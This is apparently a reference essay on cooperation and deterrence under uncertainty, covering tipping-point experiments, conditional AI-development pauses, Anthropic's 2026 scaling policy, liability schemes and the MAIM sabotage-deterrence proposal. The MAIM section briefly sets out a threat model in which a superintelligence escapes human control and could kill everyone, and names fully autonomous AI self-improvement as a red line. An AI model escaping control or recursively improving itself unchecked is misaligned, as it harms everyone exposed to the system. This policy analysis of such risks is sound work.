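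The groups that failed had a lot to gain from cooperating. Even with the widest range, buying all 200 chips would have left each student with €30. If everyone had bought only the cheap chips, catastrophe would have been certain and each would have ended with €20. Cooperation was hard because each chip did too little to reduce the danger and the buyer bore almost all of its cost.

In an earlier theoretical paper, *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, Barrett argued that when countries know where a tipping point is, and avoiding it is valuable enough, the danger of crossing it makes them keep an agreement to stay clear of it. The experiment shows that a little uncertainty is enough to remove this deterrent.

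### Unknown odds and early contributions

The students in that experiment knew the odds. *On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds* (Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues, 2014) compared known odds with unknown ones. Groups of six played for ten rounds. Each player started with €40 and could contribute €0, €2 or €4 per round. If the group's total fell short of the tipping point, everyone lost 90% of the money they had left.

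| What players knew about the tipping point | Average total contribution | Groups that reached €100 | Groups that reached €120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It was €120 | €121 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| €0 to €240, all values equally likely | €101 | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| €0 to €240, odds unknown | €83 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

At the odds in the middle row, the best total for the group as a whole was €100, because players who have already given most of their money have little left to protect. The average group contributed almost exactly that, so cooperation did not collapse, even though the group's chance of avoiding the loss was still below 50%. A reviewer should therefore separate failures of cooperation from cases where even full cooperation would leave a high risk.

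Groups seem to do worse when the odds are unknown than when they are known, but the evidence is weaker than the averages suggest. The difference was not statistically significant once Dannenberg and colleagues accounted for the groups' first proposals and first-round contributions. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* cites studies on both sides of the question. Uncertainty about a tipping point does not always reduce cooperation. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* (Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues, 2011) cites experiments in which it helped, for instance when the shared benefit was very valuable or the uncertainty was moderate.

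Before the first and sixth rounds, players proposed a total for the group. Proposals cost nothing to make, and their average was about the same whether or not players knew the tipping point. When the odds were unknown, a group's first-round contributions predicted what it later gave much better (a correlation of 0.78) than its first proposals did (0.24). In that version, the group that gave least contributed €6 in the first round and €26 in total, while the group that gave most contributed €14 in the first round and €118 in total.

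Part of this correlation must come from generous people giving both early and late. But 40% of players facing unknown odds said they gave less than planned because others gave little, compared with 3% of those who knew the tipping point. A slow start probably discouraged people who would otherwise have given more. When the tipping point is uncertain, a modest cut by every actor in the first year may therefore be better evidence of later cuts than an ambitious target for the tenth year.

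### How precise an early warning must be

Scientists sometimes detect signs that a tipping point is approaching, such as an ecosystem recovering more slowly from shocks. Such a warning could restore cooperation that uncertainty has damaged. Hurlstone, White and Newell tested this in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (2025). They had 240 members of the University of Western Australia play almost the same ten-round game with Australian dollars. In two of the four versions, players unexpectedly learned before the sixth round that the range had narrowed.

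| Range in rounds 1 to 5 | Range in rounds 6 to 10 | Average total contribution | Average chance of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| $120 exactly | $120 exactly | $119 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 | $0 to $240 | $101 | 42% |
| $0 to $240 | $84 to $156 | $109 | 38% |
| $0 to $240 | $108 to $132 | $124 | 61% |

The vaguer warning made no detectable difference, but the more precise one clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game. The chance of avoiding catastrophe rose from 42% to 61%. This increase was not statistically significant, but with ten groups per version, the experiment could have missed a real effect.

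Even after the precise warning, only two groups in ten reached $132, the total needed to be safe. Reaching it would have cost each player $22 over the whole game, $2 more than reaching the middle of the range. Self-interest explains much of the shortfall. In the paper's model, players who each maximise their own expected payoff stop at a total of about $125, very close to what the groups gave.

The precision a warning needs depends on how large the loss is and how much an actor gives up for the last unit of restraint, so a reviewer has to work it out for each policy. Hurlstone and colleagues suggest that a warning may have to locate the tipping point to within 10–30%, but that range is not a safe rule for other cases. In the chip game, students who knew the tipping point to within 7% on either side (140 to 160) failed every time. If the loss had been €30 instead of €15, the dividing line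 would have been a range about 32 chips wide, and self-interest would have supported cooperation even with a range of 135 to 165.

Barrett and Dannenberg point out that outside the laboratory, warnings can also be false or fail to appear, and they tend to arrive when there is little time left to act. In the experiment, the warning was always true, and everyone received it at once, with half the game left to play.

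### Do students tell us about states?

The players were mostly students, who took home on average about €15 in the study of unknown odds and $20 in the Australian one. None of them could be ruined, and no laboratory can reproduce a catastrophe that might end the players' country. The success rates are therefore poor forecasts of what governments would do, and an 80% success rate among groups of students doesn't mean that 80% of treaties would succeed if scientists located a tipping point.

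The comparison between versions is more useful because the same kind of people played for the same stakes and only the uncertainty changed. It tests the argument that self-interest will not sustain restraint when each unit of restraint barely lowers the danger. That argument also applies to states. Governments have advisers who can do this calculation and voters who object to paying for others, so they may respond to the incentive at least as strongly as students.

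Unlike the students, governments can also write treaties, pay each other and restrict trade with those who do not take part. Barrett and Dannenberg make this point themselves, citing the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer as enforcement that does not depend on fear of a tipping point. But the students were equals who could see exactly what everyone had given, whereas states differ in wealth, exposure to harm and what they can hide.

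Hurlstone and colleagues see a parallel in the Paris Agreement on climate change, where countries have pledged less than their collective goal requires. This shortfall matches the experiments, but differences in wealth and in the cost of cutting emissions could also cause it.

### A tipping point and a rival's threshold are different unknowns

These experiments tested uncertainty about a fact of nature, and every player knew what every other player stood to lose. A reviewer should therefore not use them to predict what happens when A is unsure of B's risk threshold.

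Uncertainty about a tipping point changes the game's payoffs, because it spreads the benefit of restraint over a wide range and can turn a coordination game into a prisoner's dilemma. Uncertainty about B's threshold doesn't change A's payoffs, but it does change how likely A thinks B is to pause. More uncertainty about B's threshold can even help. In the earlier example, a small chance that B had a *C* above 8.9, and so would pause regardless, was enough to rule out universal racing.

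Studying a tipping point does not move it, and all the actors who want to avoid it gain from knowing where it is. But B's threshold can change with its government, and B may gain by hiding or exaggerating it. Regret and worst-case calculations also suit tipping points better than B's threshold, because they treat the unknown as fixed whatever A does. B may choose differently because it expects A to pause.

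Solving one problem does not solve the other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, both firms know how fast safety is advancing, but a slowdown is harder to sustain if each can hide its latest capabilities for a time before deploying them. In the chip game, two groups in ten still bought too few chips when everyone knew the tipping point was 150.

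## Make the commitment depend on what others do

A state with a *C* of 4 will pause only if it is at least 31% sure that an equally capable rival will pause too, because it might be the only one to stop. It can avoid that danger with a conditional commitment, which takes effect only when enough others have joined and lapses if they leave.

Suppose A and B each have a *C* of 4 and can sign an agreement to pause on the same day. If either refuses to sign, neither has to pause, and both race.

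| A's payoff, *C* = 4 | B signs | B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **A signs** | 0.50 | −0.18 |
| **A refuses** | −0.18 | −0.18 |

(The worked numbers in this section are this reference's own calculations from the published models, unless the text credits them to a source.)

Without the agreement, A risked getting −0.31 by pausing alone. By signing it, A loses nothing if B refuses and gains 0.68 if B signs, so A no longer has to estimate B's risk threshold.

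The agreement can also attract a state that would not pause otherwise. Suppose B's *C* is 1. If A paused unconditionally, B would race, because racing would give it 0.57 and pausing 0.50. But if A will resume racing as soon as B does, B must choose between 0.50 from a mutual pause and 0.28 from a mutual race, so it signs. A's threat to resume is believable, because racing is A's best reply to a racing B unless A's *C* is above 8.9.

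B could still sign and cheat. If the contest is equally likely to end at any point in a fixed period, a B with a *C* of 1 gains by cheating only if it can race in secret for more than about 76% of that period. If its *C* is 0, 28% is enough.

These results assume that a pause preserves each state's position. A leader with an 88% chance of winning may expect its rival to catch up during the pause, which would cut the leader's chance to 50%. If the leader's *C* is 1, it gets 0.60 from a mutual race and refuses to sign. It would sign only if its *C* were above about 1.7.

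### What the agreement has to specify

| Part | What the parties have to settle | A weak version |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | What event starts the restraint | "When conditions allow" |
| Membership | Who must join, by name or by number | "Other leading developers" |
| Evidence of compliance | How each party will know that the others have stopped | Each party's own announcements |
| Exit | What releases a party, and how much notice it must give | A right to revise the commitment at any time |
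| Fallback | What each party does if the agreement never starts or collapses | Nothing |

The trigger for a conditional commitment is easy to get wrong. If A promises to stop once B has stopped, and B promises to stop once A has, both can carry on forever without breaking their promises. It is better for the commitment to depend on how many actors have signed, and for all of them to start on the same date.

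Exit involves a compromise. A party that can leave overnight loses little if another cheats, but its signature then gives the others little security.

### How many have to join

With more than two actors, the parties also have to choose a minimum number of members. Suppose there are five developers. Each developer that pauses loses 4 but makes the world safer by an amount worth 2 to every developer, including itself. A developer that pauses alone ends up with −2, so without an agreement nobody pauses, although each would get 6 if all five did.

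| Minimum number of members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | If one developer refuses for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 6 | Three of the other four can still start |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | The other four can still start, if all of them join |
| 5 | 6 | No outsiders | Nobody pauses |

With any of these minimums, no developer ends up pausing alone. But if the minimum is three, outsiders do better than members, so each developer would rather the others sign, and all five may wait. If the minimum is five, nobody gains by waiting, but a single refusal prevents the pause from taking effect.

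A lower minimum doesn't help if the developer that refuses is indispensable. Suppose one developer doubts the danger but creates most of it, so its pause would be worth 8 to each of the others, while each of the others' pauses is worth only 0.5. If the other four pause without it, they get −2 each. The agreement therefore has to require that developer to be a member, which gives it a veto.

### Barrett's treaty model

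In the table above, a treaty with a minimum of five members stops altogether if one leaves. *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (Barrett, 2013) shows that a smaller adjustment than stopping altogether can sometimes keep everyone in. In one game, six players each have €40, and unless they contribute a total of €120, each has a 90% chance of losing whatever they have left. If nobody contributes, each player keeps €4 on average, compared with €20 if everyone contributes €20.

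Suppose all six sign a treaty to contribute €20 each, and then one leaves. The other five do best by cutting their total to €84, or €16.80 each. The player who left can now pay the missing €36 and keep €4, or pay nothing and have a 10% chance of keeping €40, which is also worth €4. Leaving therefore reduces that player's payoff from €20 to €4, so nobody leaves.

At exactly €84, the player who left is indifferent between paying the rest and not paying, so the members would have to contribute slightly more. They must also stick to that amount and trust that player to pay the rest. Barrett justifies this by the legal principle that treaties bind their parties, but members facing a real catastrophe might give in and pay the whole €120, which would make leaving profitable.

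When Milinski and colleagues ran a ten-round version of this game without a treaty, only five of the ten groups reached €120. Barrett attributes the failures mainly to a ban on communication. A similar experiment by Dannenberg and colleagues supports this explanation. Its players could propose totals, and all ten groups that knew the tipping point reached it.

Barrett uses a larger model to show when such treaties fail. In one example, 20 countries must together cut emissions by 600 units to avoid a catastrophe. Cutting *q* units costs a country *q*²/2, and every unit cut anywhere also brings each country a benefit of 1 by slowing gradual climate change. For the group, the catastrophe is worth avoiding if it would cost each country at least 50. But the treaty holds only if the catastrophe would cost each country at least 420.5, because that is what a country saves, on net, by cutting 1 unit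 instead of its share of 30. Barrett finds that no treaty avoids the catastrophe when its cost to each country is between those two figures.

If slowing gradual climate change had no value, both figures would be 450. This side benefit therefore gives the group a much stronger reason to act but barely strengthens the treaty, because each country gets most of the benefit from action by the other 19.

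Uncertainty about the tipping point weakens the treaty, as it weakened cooperation in the chip game. If the tipping point is equally likely to be anywhere from 550 to 650, the countries need to cut 32.5 units each to be safe. A country's last unit then costs it 32.5, brings it a side benefit of 1, and lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1 percentage point. Self-interest supports that unit only if the catastrophe would cost the country at least 3,150. (Barrett's published figure for this case is even higher, 9,923.)

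Barrett advises negotiators to look for strategies that don't depend on a natural tipping point. One example is the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions, which turned a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. A minimum-participation rule can have a similar effect because it creates an artificial tipping point whose position everyone knows.

### What AI developers promised in 2026

Before 2026, Anthropic promised to reduce its own models' risks to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, replaced that promise with a partly conditional commitment. The policy argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

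Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* separates what the company plans to do regardless of what other companies do from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. An appendix adds commitments that apply if Anthropic can be confident that other relevant developers are also following the recommendations. Version 3.4 (2026), in force since July, still includes an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

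According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic also decided that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This protects Anthropic from being overtaken. But if two developers both follow this rule, neither will pause in a close race. They will never pause together, because at most one of them can be well ahead.

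The commitments about competitors are closer to a participation rule, but Anthropic itself has to judge whether it is confident in its competitors. The fallback is more definite. Whatever its competitors do, Anthropic says it will keep safeguards against chemical and biological misuse at least as strong as its current ones and publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months.

The old policy also had a badly designed trigger. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, reaching a higher capability threshold could have required very costly safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that it had reached one. An outside body would be a better judge of whether a threshold has been reached.

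Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision of Anthropic's policy, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy had always warned that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers weren't adhering to similar ones. But he says it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself to pause unilaterally, and that the company was responsible for that impression. A competitor that planned around it would have misjudged what Anthropic would do.

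In July, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter asking for tools for deliberate pacing. Two months later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, set out his plan for a slowdown in three steps:

1. Each leading developer gives independent evaluators ongoing access to its systems, similar to an employee's.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
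3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic adopted the first step on its own, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk agreed with Amodei but said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed to Meta's decision to delay a model, ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

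OpenAI matched the step that would let outsiders check for restraint, but that step doesn't itself slow anyone down. It is a reasonable place to start because the later steps need evidence of compliance, but taking it reveals little about whether either company would accept a limit on its progress. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk fully endorsed the plan. It also notes that Anthropic was preparing for a possible stock market listing and that Musk's company xAI had raised $20 billion, and a pause is more expensive for a company whose investors expect growth.

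The second step faces legal obstacles. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei saying that some useful forms of coordination would need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back products. He also insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. Unless China joins, the slowdown can therefore last only as long as the American lead allows.

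The third step needs both the US and Chinese governments, and no minimum-participation rule can make up for the absence of either. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto describes Trump and Xi as each holding a key to the solution. Trump has rejected a slowdown.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned to legislation. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the five principles Amodei proposes for it: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI systems building their own successors), and pacing. If a law applied to every developer in a country, they wouldn't have to guess whether their domestic rivals would hold back. It wouldn't apply to foreign developers, so governments would still have to guess whether developers abroad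 would hold back.

### What happens when rivals copy each other

A conditional commitment is a promise to hold back if the rival does and resume if it resumes. In the race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, 338 people recruited online could copy each other's choices but couldn't make binding promises. The winner received a prize worth far more than any single round. Over nine rounds, the expected length of a race, a player who always chose Safe would finish 4.5 steps behind one who always chose Unsafe.

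Participants who were behind chose Unsafe more often than those who were ahead, though the statistical support for this was weak. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about a quarter lower for each extra step of lead. If only the leader had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated odds rose slightly with each extra step. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that these are associations, because each choice depended on everything both players had done before.

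They also simulated a population of players who each used one of four strategies: always Safe, always Unsafe, and two that copied the opponent's last move, one starting with Safe and the other with Unsafe. When players strongly favoured strategies that earned more, the most successful strategy depended on the maximum risk of a setback.

| Maximum risk to the player who chooses Unsafe | Most successful strategy |
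|---|---|
| 10% | Always Unsafe |
| 60% | Start Unsafe, then copy |
| 90% | Start Safe, then copy |

In the simulation, starting with restraint and then copying the rival did best only when unsafe development was very dangerous to the developer itself. If a player who starts Safe meets one who starts Unsafe and both copy each other, they swap places every round and never choose Safe together. A conditional pause that lapses after a violation therefore needs a way to resume, such as a date on which both sides stop again.

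The experiment didn't test pledges. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest that later versions could test commitments, monitoring and coordinated slowdowns. They also suggest testing whether protecting players who fall behind reduces their incentive to take risks to catch up.

### Change what winning and losing are worth

A state has less need to trust its rival if it loses less by coming second. Tan doubts that voluntary pauses will work, because they leave the payoffs unchanged. A conditional pause changes what a party gains by resuming, but only if the others can respond before the race ends. Tan proposes changing the payoffs directly by penalizing whoever deploys an unsafe AGI and giving the loser of the race a share of the benefits.

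The earlier example of Tan's model assumed a deployment cost of 8, an 80% chance that the AGI is safe, and a loss of 100 to each player in a catastrophe. In that example, each player will deploy once the AGI is worth more than 10, whereas someone who counted both players' losses would wait until it was worth 60.

| Change | Players are willing to deploy once the AGI is worth more than |
|---|---|
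| None | 10 |
| Liability of 100 | 35 |
| Liability of 200 | 60 |
| Loser gets 25% of the prize | 20 |
| Loser gets 42% of the prize | 60 |
| Loser gets 25%, and liability of 80 | 60 |

In general, liability alone has to be 2*D*, twice the damage the catastrophe would do to each player. Prize-sharing alone has to give the loser a share of (1 − π)*D*/[*I* + 2(1 − π)*D*], where π is the chance that the AGI is safe and *I* is the cost of deploying it. If that damage is 1,000 instead of 100, the liability rises to 2,000 and the share to 49%. Tan recommends using both because, as the last row of the table shows, a 25% share cuts the liability needed from 200 to 80.

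Nobody could collect liability after a catastrophe that killed everyone, so Tan proposes making the developer hand over money before it deploys, through an escrow account or a catastrophe bond. The developer forfeits the money if it deploys without an independent safety certificate, whether or not any harm follows. The amount can also be smaller than the liability. The developer would pay the 200 in the table only after a catastrophe, which has a 20% chance, so a certain loss of 40 would deter it equally well.

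Even so, no company or government could put up a meaningful fraction of the cost of human extinction. Tan concedes this, and considers liability most useful for severe disasters that humanity would survive, where even a smaller sum would delay deployment somewhat. Tan also concedes that a developer might gladly forfeit the money if winning would give it total dominance. An escrow account also needs a custodian that the developer can't overrule, which is easier to arrange for a company than for a nuclear-armed state.

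Prize-sharing directly addresses the desire for dominance, but it relies on the winner to share after it has won. Tan suggests a windfall clause, a treaty that redistributes the profits from AGI. If the winner gained military and economic superiority, nobody could make it honour the treaty. The rising players in Abbink and colleagues' experiment had the same problem when they promised to share tokens later, because by then their partners would be too weak to enforce the promise. States could reduce the problem by sharing part of the prize in advance, for example by giving each side a stake in the other's AI companies, although a victorious government could still confiscate the other side's stake.

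## Decide how clearly to declare a red line

In a conditional commitment, a state offers to restrain itself if a rival does the same. If the rival refuses, the state can still declare a red line by saying it will respond if the rival crosses a certain limit. This also implies a promise not to respond that way if the rival stays below the limit, because a rival that expects the same treatment either way has no reason to stay below it. The state has to decide how precisely to describe the limit and, separately, the response.

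### The limit

Suppose B gains 1 from each unit of a dangerous activity and can carry out up to 100 units. A could announce a limit of exactly 80, or it could stay vague, so that B thinks the limit is equally likely to be anywhere between 60 and 100.

| What A's response would cost B | Exact limit of 80 | Vague limit between 60 and 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | B stops at 80 | B stops at 60 |
| 30 | B stops at 80 | B goes to 100 |

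With the vague limit, each unit above 60 adds 2.5 percentage points to the chance of a response. If a response would cause B a loss of 60, each extra unit brings an expected loss of 1.5 and a gain of 1, so B stops sooner than it would at the exact limit. If the loss would be 30, the expected loss per unit is 0.75, and B keeps going until it is certain to have crossed the limit. The vague limit therefore deters more only if B would lose more from a response than it would gain by going through the whole uncertain range. The students in Barrett and Dannenberg's chip game faced a similar tradeoff, but they could not narrow the uncertain range, as A can.

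With an exact limit, B knows what to avoid, but also knows that 79 units are safe. The limit also binds A, which has to respond or back down in public if B openly goes to 85. Altman and Powers (2022), in *When Redlines Fail*, warn that an adversary can ignore a red line and force the declarer to decide how to respond.

If A leaves its limit vague, it can overlook a breach that is small or looks like a mistake. But B may cross the limit without realizing it and then see A's response as unprovoked aggression. And if A lets B go from 60 to 70 without reacting, B can't tell whether the limit is above 70 or A was bluffing.

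A's choice of what to measure can matter more than the exact wording of the limit. States that try to stop others from acquiring nuclear weapons could draw the line at enriching uranium, building a weapon or testing one. Altman and Miller examine the weaknesses a country could exploit in each. A test is easy to detect, but by then the country has a bomb. Enrichment happens much earlier, but many power stations also need enriched uranium, so the country can say its purpose is peaceful.

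### The response

A precise threat lets B calculate whether crossing the line is worth it. If B expects to gain 40 by crossing and lose 30 from the sanctions A threatens, B still comes out ahead by crossing. A precise threat also gives B time to prepare for those sanctions, and it commits A to them even if they turn out to be a bad idea. If A says only that it will respond, it can fit the response to the circumstances, but B may conclude that A has no response planned.

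A vague policy can help when a government needs to influence two actors in opposite directions. *Strategic Ambiguity or Commitment* models the American policy of not saying whether the United States would defend Taiwan against China. A firm promise would give Taiwan less reason to pay for its own defences, while a declaration of neutrality would invite an attack. In the model, ambiguity deters best because China behaves as if the United States would fight, while Taiwan behaves as if it would have to defend itself alone.

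For example, suppose China holds back only if it thinks the chance of American intervention is above 70%, and Taiwan invests in defence only if it thinks the chance is below 50%. Both can't happen if the two sides believe the same probability. But if nobody knows more than that the chance is between 20% and 90%, and each side plans for the figure that is worse for it, China assumes 90% and holds back, while Taiwan assumes 20% and invests. The policy fails if either side is optimistic, and the United States can't easily check whether one is.

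### Doubt about whether a state is armed

A state can also leave others unsure whether it is able to respond. Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, work out when this discourages the spread of weapons. In their model, a small power may try to build advanced weapons. A big power can't see whether the attempt has succeeded unless the small power admits inspectors. The big power then decides whether to attack.

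A could be a dove, which never attacks, a hawk, which attacks whether or not B is armed, or an opportunist, which attacks only if B is unarmed. If B has to disclose whether it is armed, being unarmed leaves it exposed to opportunists, so it tries to arm. If B can keep this secret, some opportunists hold back because B might be armed, which gives B some of the protection of weapons without having to arm.

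In the model, an armed B keeps quiet about its weapons because there is a small chance that it is what Baliga and Sjöström call "crazy", for instance willing to share its weapons with terrorists. If B revealed its weapons when A expected secrecy, A could conclude that B was crazy and attack to disarm it. If A had no such fear, an armed B would always disclose, A would take any B that stayed quiet to be unarmed, and there would be no ambiguity.

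In an illustrative case, A has a 50% chance of being a dove, 35% of being an opportunist and 15% of being a hawk. B has a 10% chance of being crazy, and a weapons programme has a 50% chance of success. The programme's cost is expressed as a percentage of the protection B could expect from it in a war.

| Policy | B ends up armed | A attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure, at any of the costs below | 50% | 33% |
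| Ambiguity, programme costs 46% | 16% | 46% |
| Ambiguity, programme costs 40% | 31% | 40% |
| Ambiguity, programme costs 30% | 50% | 33% |

(A's gain from attacking is spread evenly between −10 and 10. Attacking an armed B costs A an extra 10, and leaving it alone costs A 2, or 12 if B is crazy. An attack costs B 10 if it is unarmed and 1 if it is armed.)

In the second row, ambiguity cuts the chance that B is armed from 50% to 16%, and every kind of A prefers ambiguity to disclosure. But A also attacks more often, because B is usually unarmed and most opportunists risk an attack. A policy can therefore slow the spread of weapons and still make war more likely. In the third row, some opportunists would rather have inspections. In the last row, the programme is so cheap that B always tries to arm, and A gains nothing by staying uninformed.

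So A benefits from ambiguity only if weapons are cheap enough that B would try to build them under inspection, but expensive enough that B would rather rely on A's doubt about whether B is armed. The chance that A is a hawk must also be fairly low, because that doubt doesn't protect B from a hawk.

Baliga and Sjöström find that A's public statements can mislead too. In one equilibrium in the third and fourth rows, A demands inspections only if it is an opportunist that would use the results. B responds to the demand by trying to arm. Doves and hawks both want B unarmed, and inspection results wouldn't change their plans, so both sound conciliatory.

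Saddam Hussein appears to have relied on this kind of doubt. Iraq no longer had weapons of mass destruction in the late 1990s, but he rejected advice to prove it because he thought that would embolden his enemies. The United States invaded in 2003, citing weapons of mass destruction.

*Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* (Hummel, 2015) studies a state with two possible enemies, one that would attack it for being weak and one that would attack to stop it from becoming strong. Whether the state can remain ambiguous depends on how hawkish the two are and how good their intelligence is. This suggests that the value of ambiguity depends on which adversaries are watching. However, the model is about hidden weapons rather than hidden limits, so it doesn't show that a vague red line deters.

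### Kennedy's warnings of September 1962

John F. Kennedy's warnings about Cuba set a fairly clear limit but left the U.S. response vague. On 4 September he said that if the Soviet Union placed offensive weapons there, "the gravest issues would arise". Nine days later he said more bluntly that the United States would "do whatever must be done" to protect itself and its allies, as University of Virginia Press' *Introduction to The Presidential Recordings of John F. Kennedy, Volume 4* recounts. Soviet documents released by the National Security Archive (2013) and the chronology in the U.S. State Department's *Cuban Missile Crisis* show how late these warnings came.

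| Date in 1962 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 May | The Soviet General Staff presents a plan to send nuclear missiles to Cuba |
| 10 June | The Soviet leadership approves it |
| July | Nikita Khrushchev and Fidel Castro reach a secret agreement |
| 4 September | Kennedy gives his first warning |
| 7 September | Khrushchev adds short-range nuclear weapons to the plan |
| 13 September | Kennedy gives his second warning |
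| 4 October | The first nuclear warheads reach Cuba |
| 14 October | An American aircraft photographs the missile sites |

The Soviet leadership approved the plan to put nuclear missiles in Cuba almost three months before Kennedy first warned against it. A warning in May could have influenced Khrushchev before he made the decision. By September, he could heed a warning only by reversing an operation already under way and breaking a promise to Castro. Nobody can know whether an earlier warning would have stopped him.

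The September warnings may still have affected what Khrushchev expected. A CIA study (1964) concluded that he revised his view of the likely American response between September and early October. He added the weapons three days after the first warning, but the documents don't give a reason for that decision.

Kennedy thought his warning about offensive weapons had been clear. In *Letter From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev, October 25, 1962* (Kennedy, 1962), he reminded Khrushchev that he had given it "very plainly". But the two governments disagreed about what counted as offensive. The Soviet missiles were meant to deter an American invasion of Cuba, and when Khrushchev promised to remove them, he called them "the weapons you call offensive".

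The vague threat also hid the fact that Kennedy had not planned a response. In a first-hand account published by the Arms Control Association, a former official recalls that the administration, relying on Soviet assurances, had not debated in advance what it would do about missiles in Cuba. Kennedy had made a threat about something he did not expect to happen. When it happened, he had to choose a response within days, under pressure from his own public statements.

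American aircraft could spot missile sites in Cuba but not warheads. About 100 short-range nuclear warheads stayed there until 1 December, more than a month after Khrushchev agreed to withdraw, and American intelligence never found them. A limit on warheads would have been as clear as a limit on missiles, but the United States could not have enforced it.

### A red line for superintelligence

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a red line for AI in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They expect that a state trying to dominate others by building superintelligence would endanger its rivals either way, since it could overpower them if it kept control of the system, and the system could kill everyone if it didn't. They argue that AI projects are hard to protect, so a rival can threaten to sabotage one before it is finished, which gives a state that expects this less reason to begin.

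They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that deterred nuclear war. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, while MAIM relies on the threat of stopping a project before it succeeds. In Tan's model, a player could only lead the race or follow, but MAIM adds the option of stopping the leader.

Hendrycks and colleagues claim that a state can expect sabotage if any rival believes the state's project poses an unacceptable risk. If that is right, the rival with the lowest risk threshold, among those capable of sabotage, sets the limit for everyone. In a voluntary pause, by contrast, the least cautious actor usually decides whether restraint holds. The thresholds of the most and least cautious actors could differ greatly. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a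 three-in-a-million chance that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race might accept a 10% or greater chance of losing control.

The main limit they propose is on "intelligence recursion", meaning AI systems doing AI research with full autonomy. In their example, a developer makes 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if this made progress only ten times faster overall, a decade of AI development would take a year. An appendix also names expert-level virology and highly sophisticated cyberattacks as critical capabilities.

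A rival's response would escalate in steps:

1. Espionage, to find out what the project is doing.
2. Covert sabotage, to slow the project down.
3. Overt sabotage, which openly disrupts it.
4. Physical attacks on AI facilities, which Hendrycks and colleagues think are probably unnecessary.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats to targets unrelated to AI.

They want states to discuss these steps in advance, so that no one mistakes a limited act of sabotage for the start of a war. They also recommend building data centres far from cities and not fortifying them, because a state that made its project invulnerable would frighten its rivals. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar vulnerability when they limited their missile defences in 1972. Inspections would help states tell a dangerous project from an ordinary AI service. They intend the standoff to give way to a more cooperative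 arrangement rather than last for decades.

### Objections and replies

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky has called for an international moratorium on advanced AI, agrees that states will act if a rival is building superintelligence. But MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that the proposed threat would not reliably deter states. Hendrycks and Khoja, both researchers at the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, reply to this kind of criticism in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025).

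**The red line is unclear.** MIRI points out that AI takes over research gradually, so a developer can approach full autonomy in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. Setting the red line earlier is hard because a model that is better at ordinary programming is probably better at AI research too.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that "AGI" would be too vague to use as a limit, but they reply that a huge fleet of AIs designing its successors without human help is specific enough. They expect continuing talks to clarify the details, and they argue that deterrence can work without an exact limit. American generals, for example, have said that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested where that line is.

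The cyberattack example is weaker support for vague red lines than it seems. Rivals may have left the American power grid alone for other reasons. A vague limit also works best when the threatened response would harm rivals far more than they could gain by getting close to the line, as nuclear retaliation would. Sabotage is a much milder response, so a state might be willing to test how far it can go before provoking it.

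**Rivals can't see how far a project has progressed.** MIRI notes that developers struggle to predict what their next model will be able to do, and that a model can improve after its main training is over. A foreign government knows even less. MIRI also finds the plan circular, because the threat of sabotage is supposed to persuade states to open their projects to inspection, but a rival needs the information from those inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

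The researcher David Abecassis adds that a recursion might take only days or weeks, which would leave no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections it takes months to years, and that if it turns out to be too fast, greater transparency could support an earlier limit. They also argue that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That may be true, but it doesn't make the limit easier to enforce, because a state that can't see the line being crossed will either respond too late or attack a project that never crossed it.

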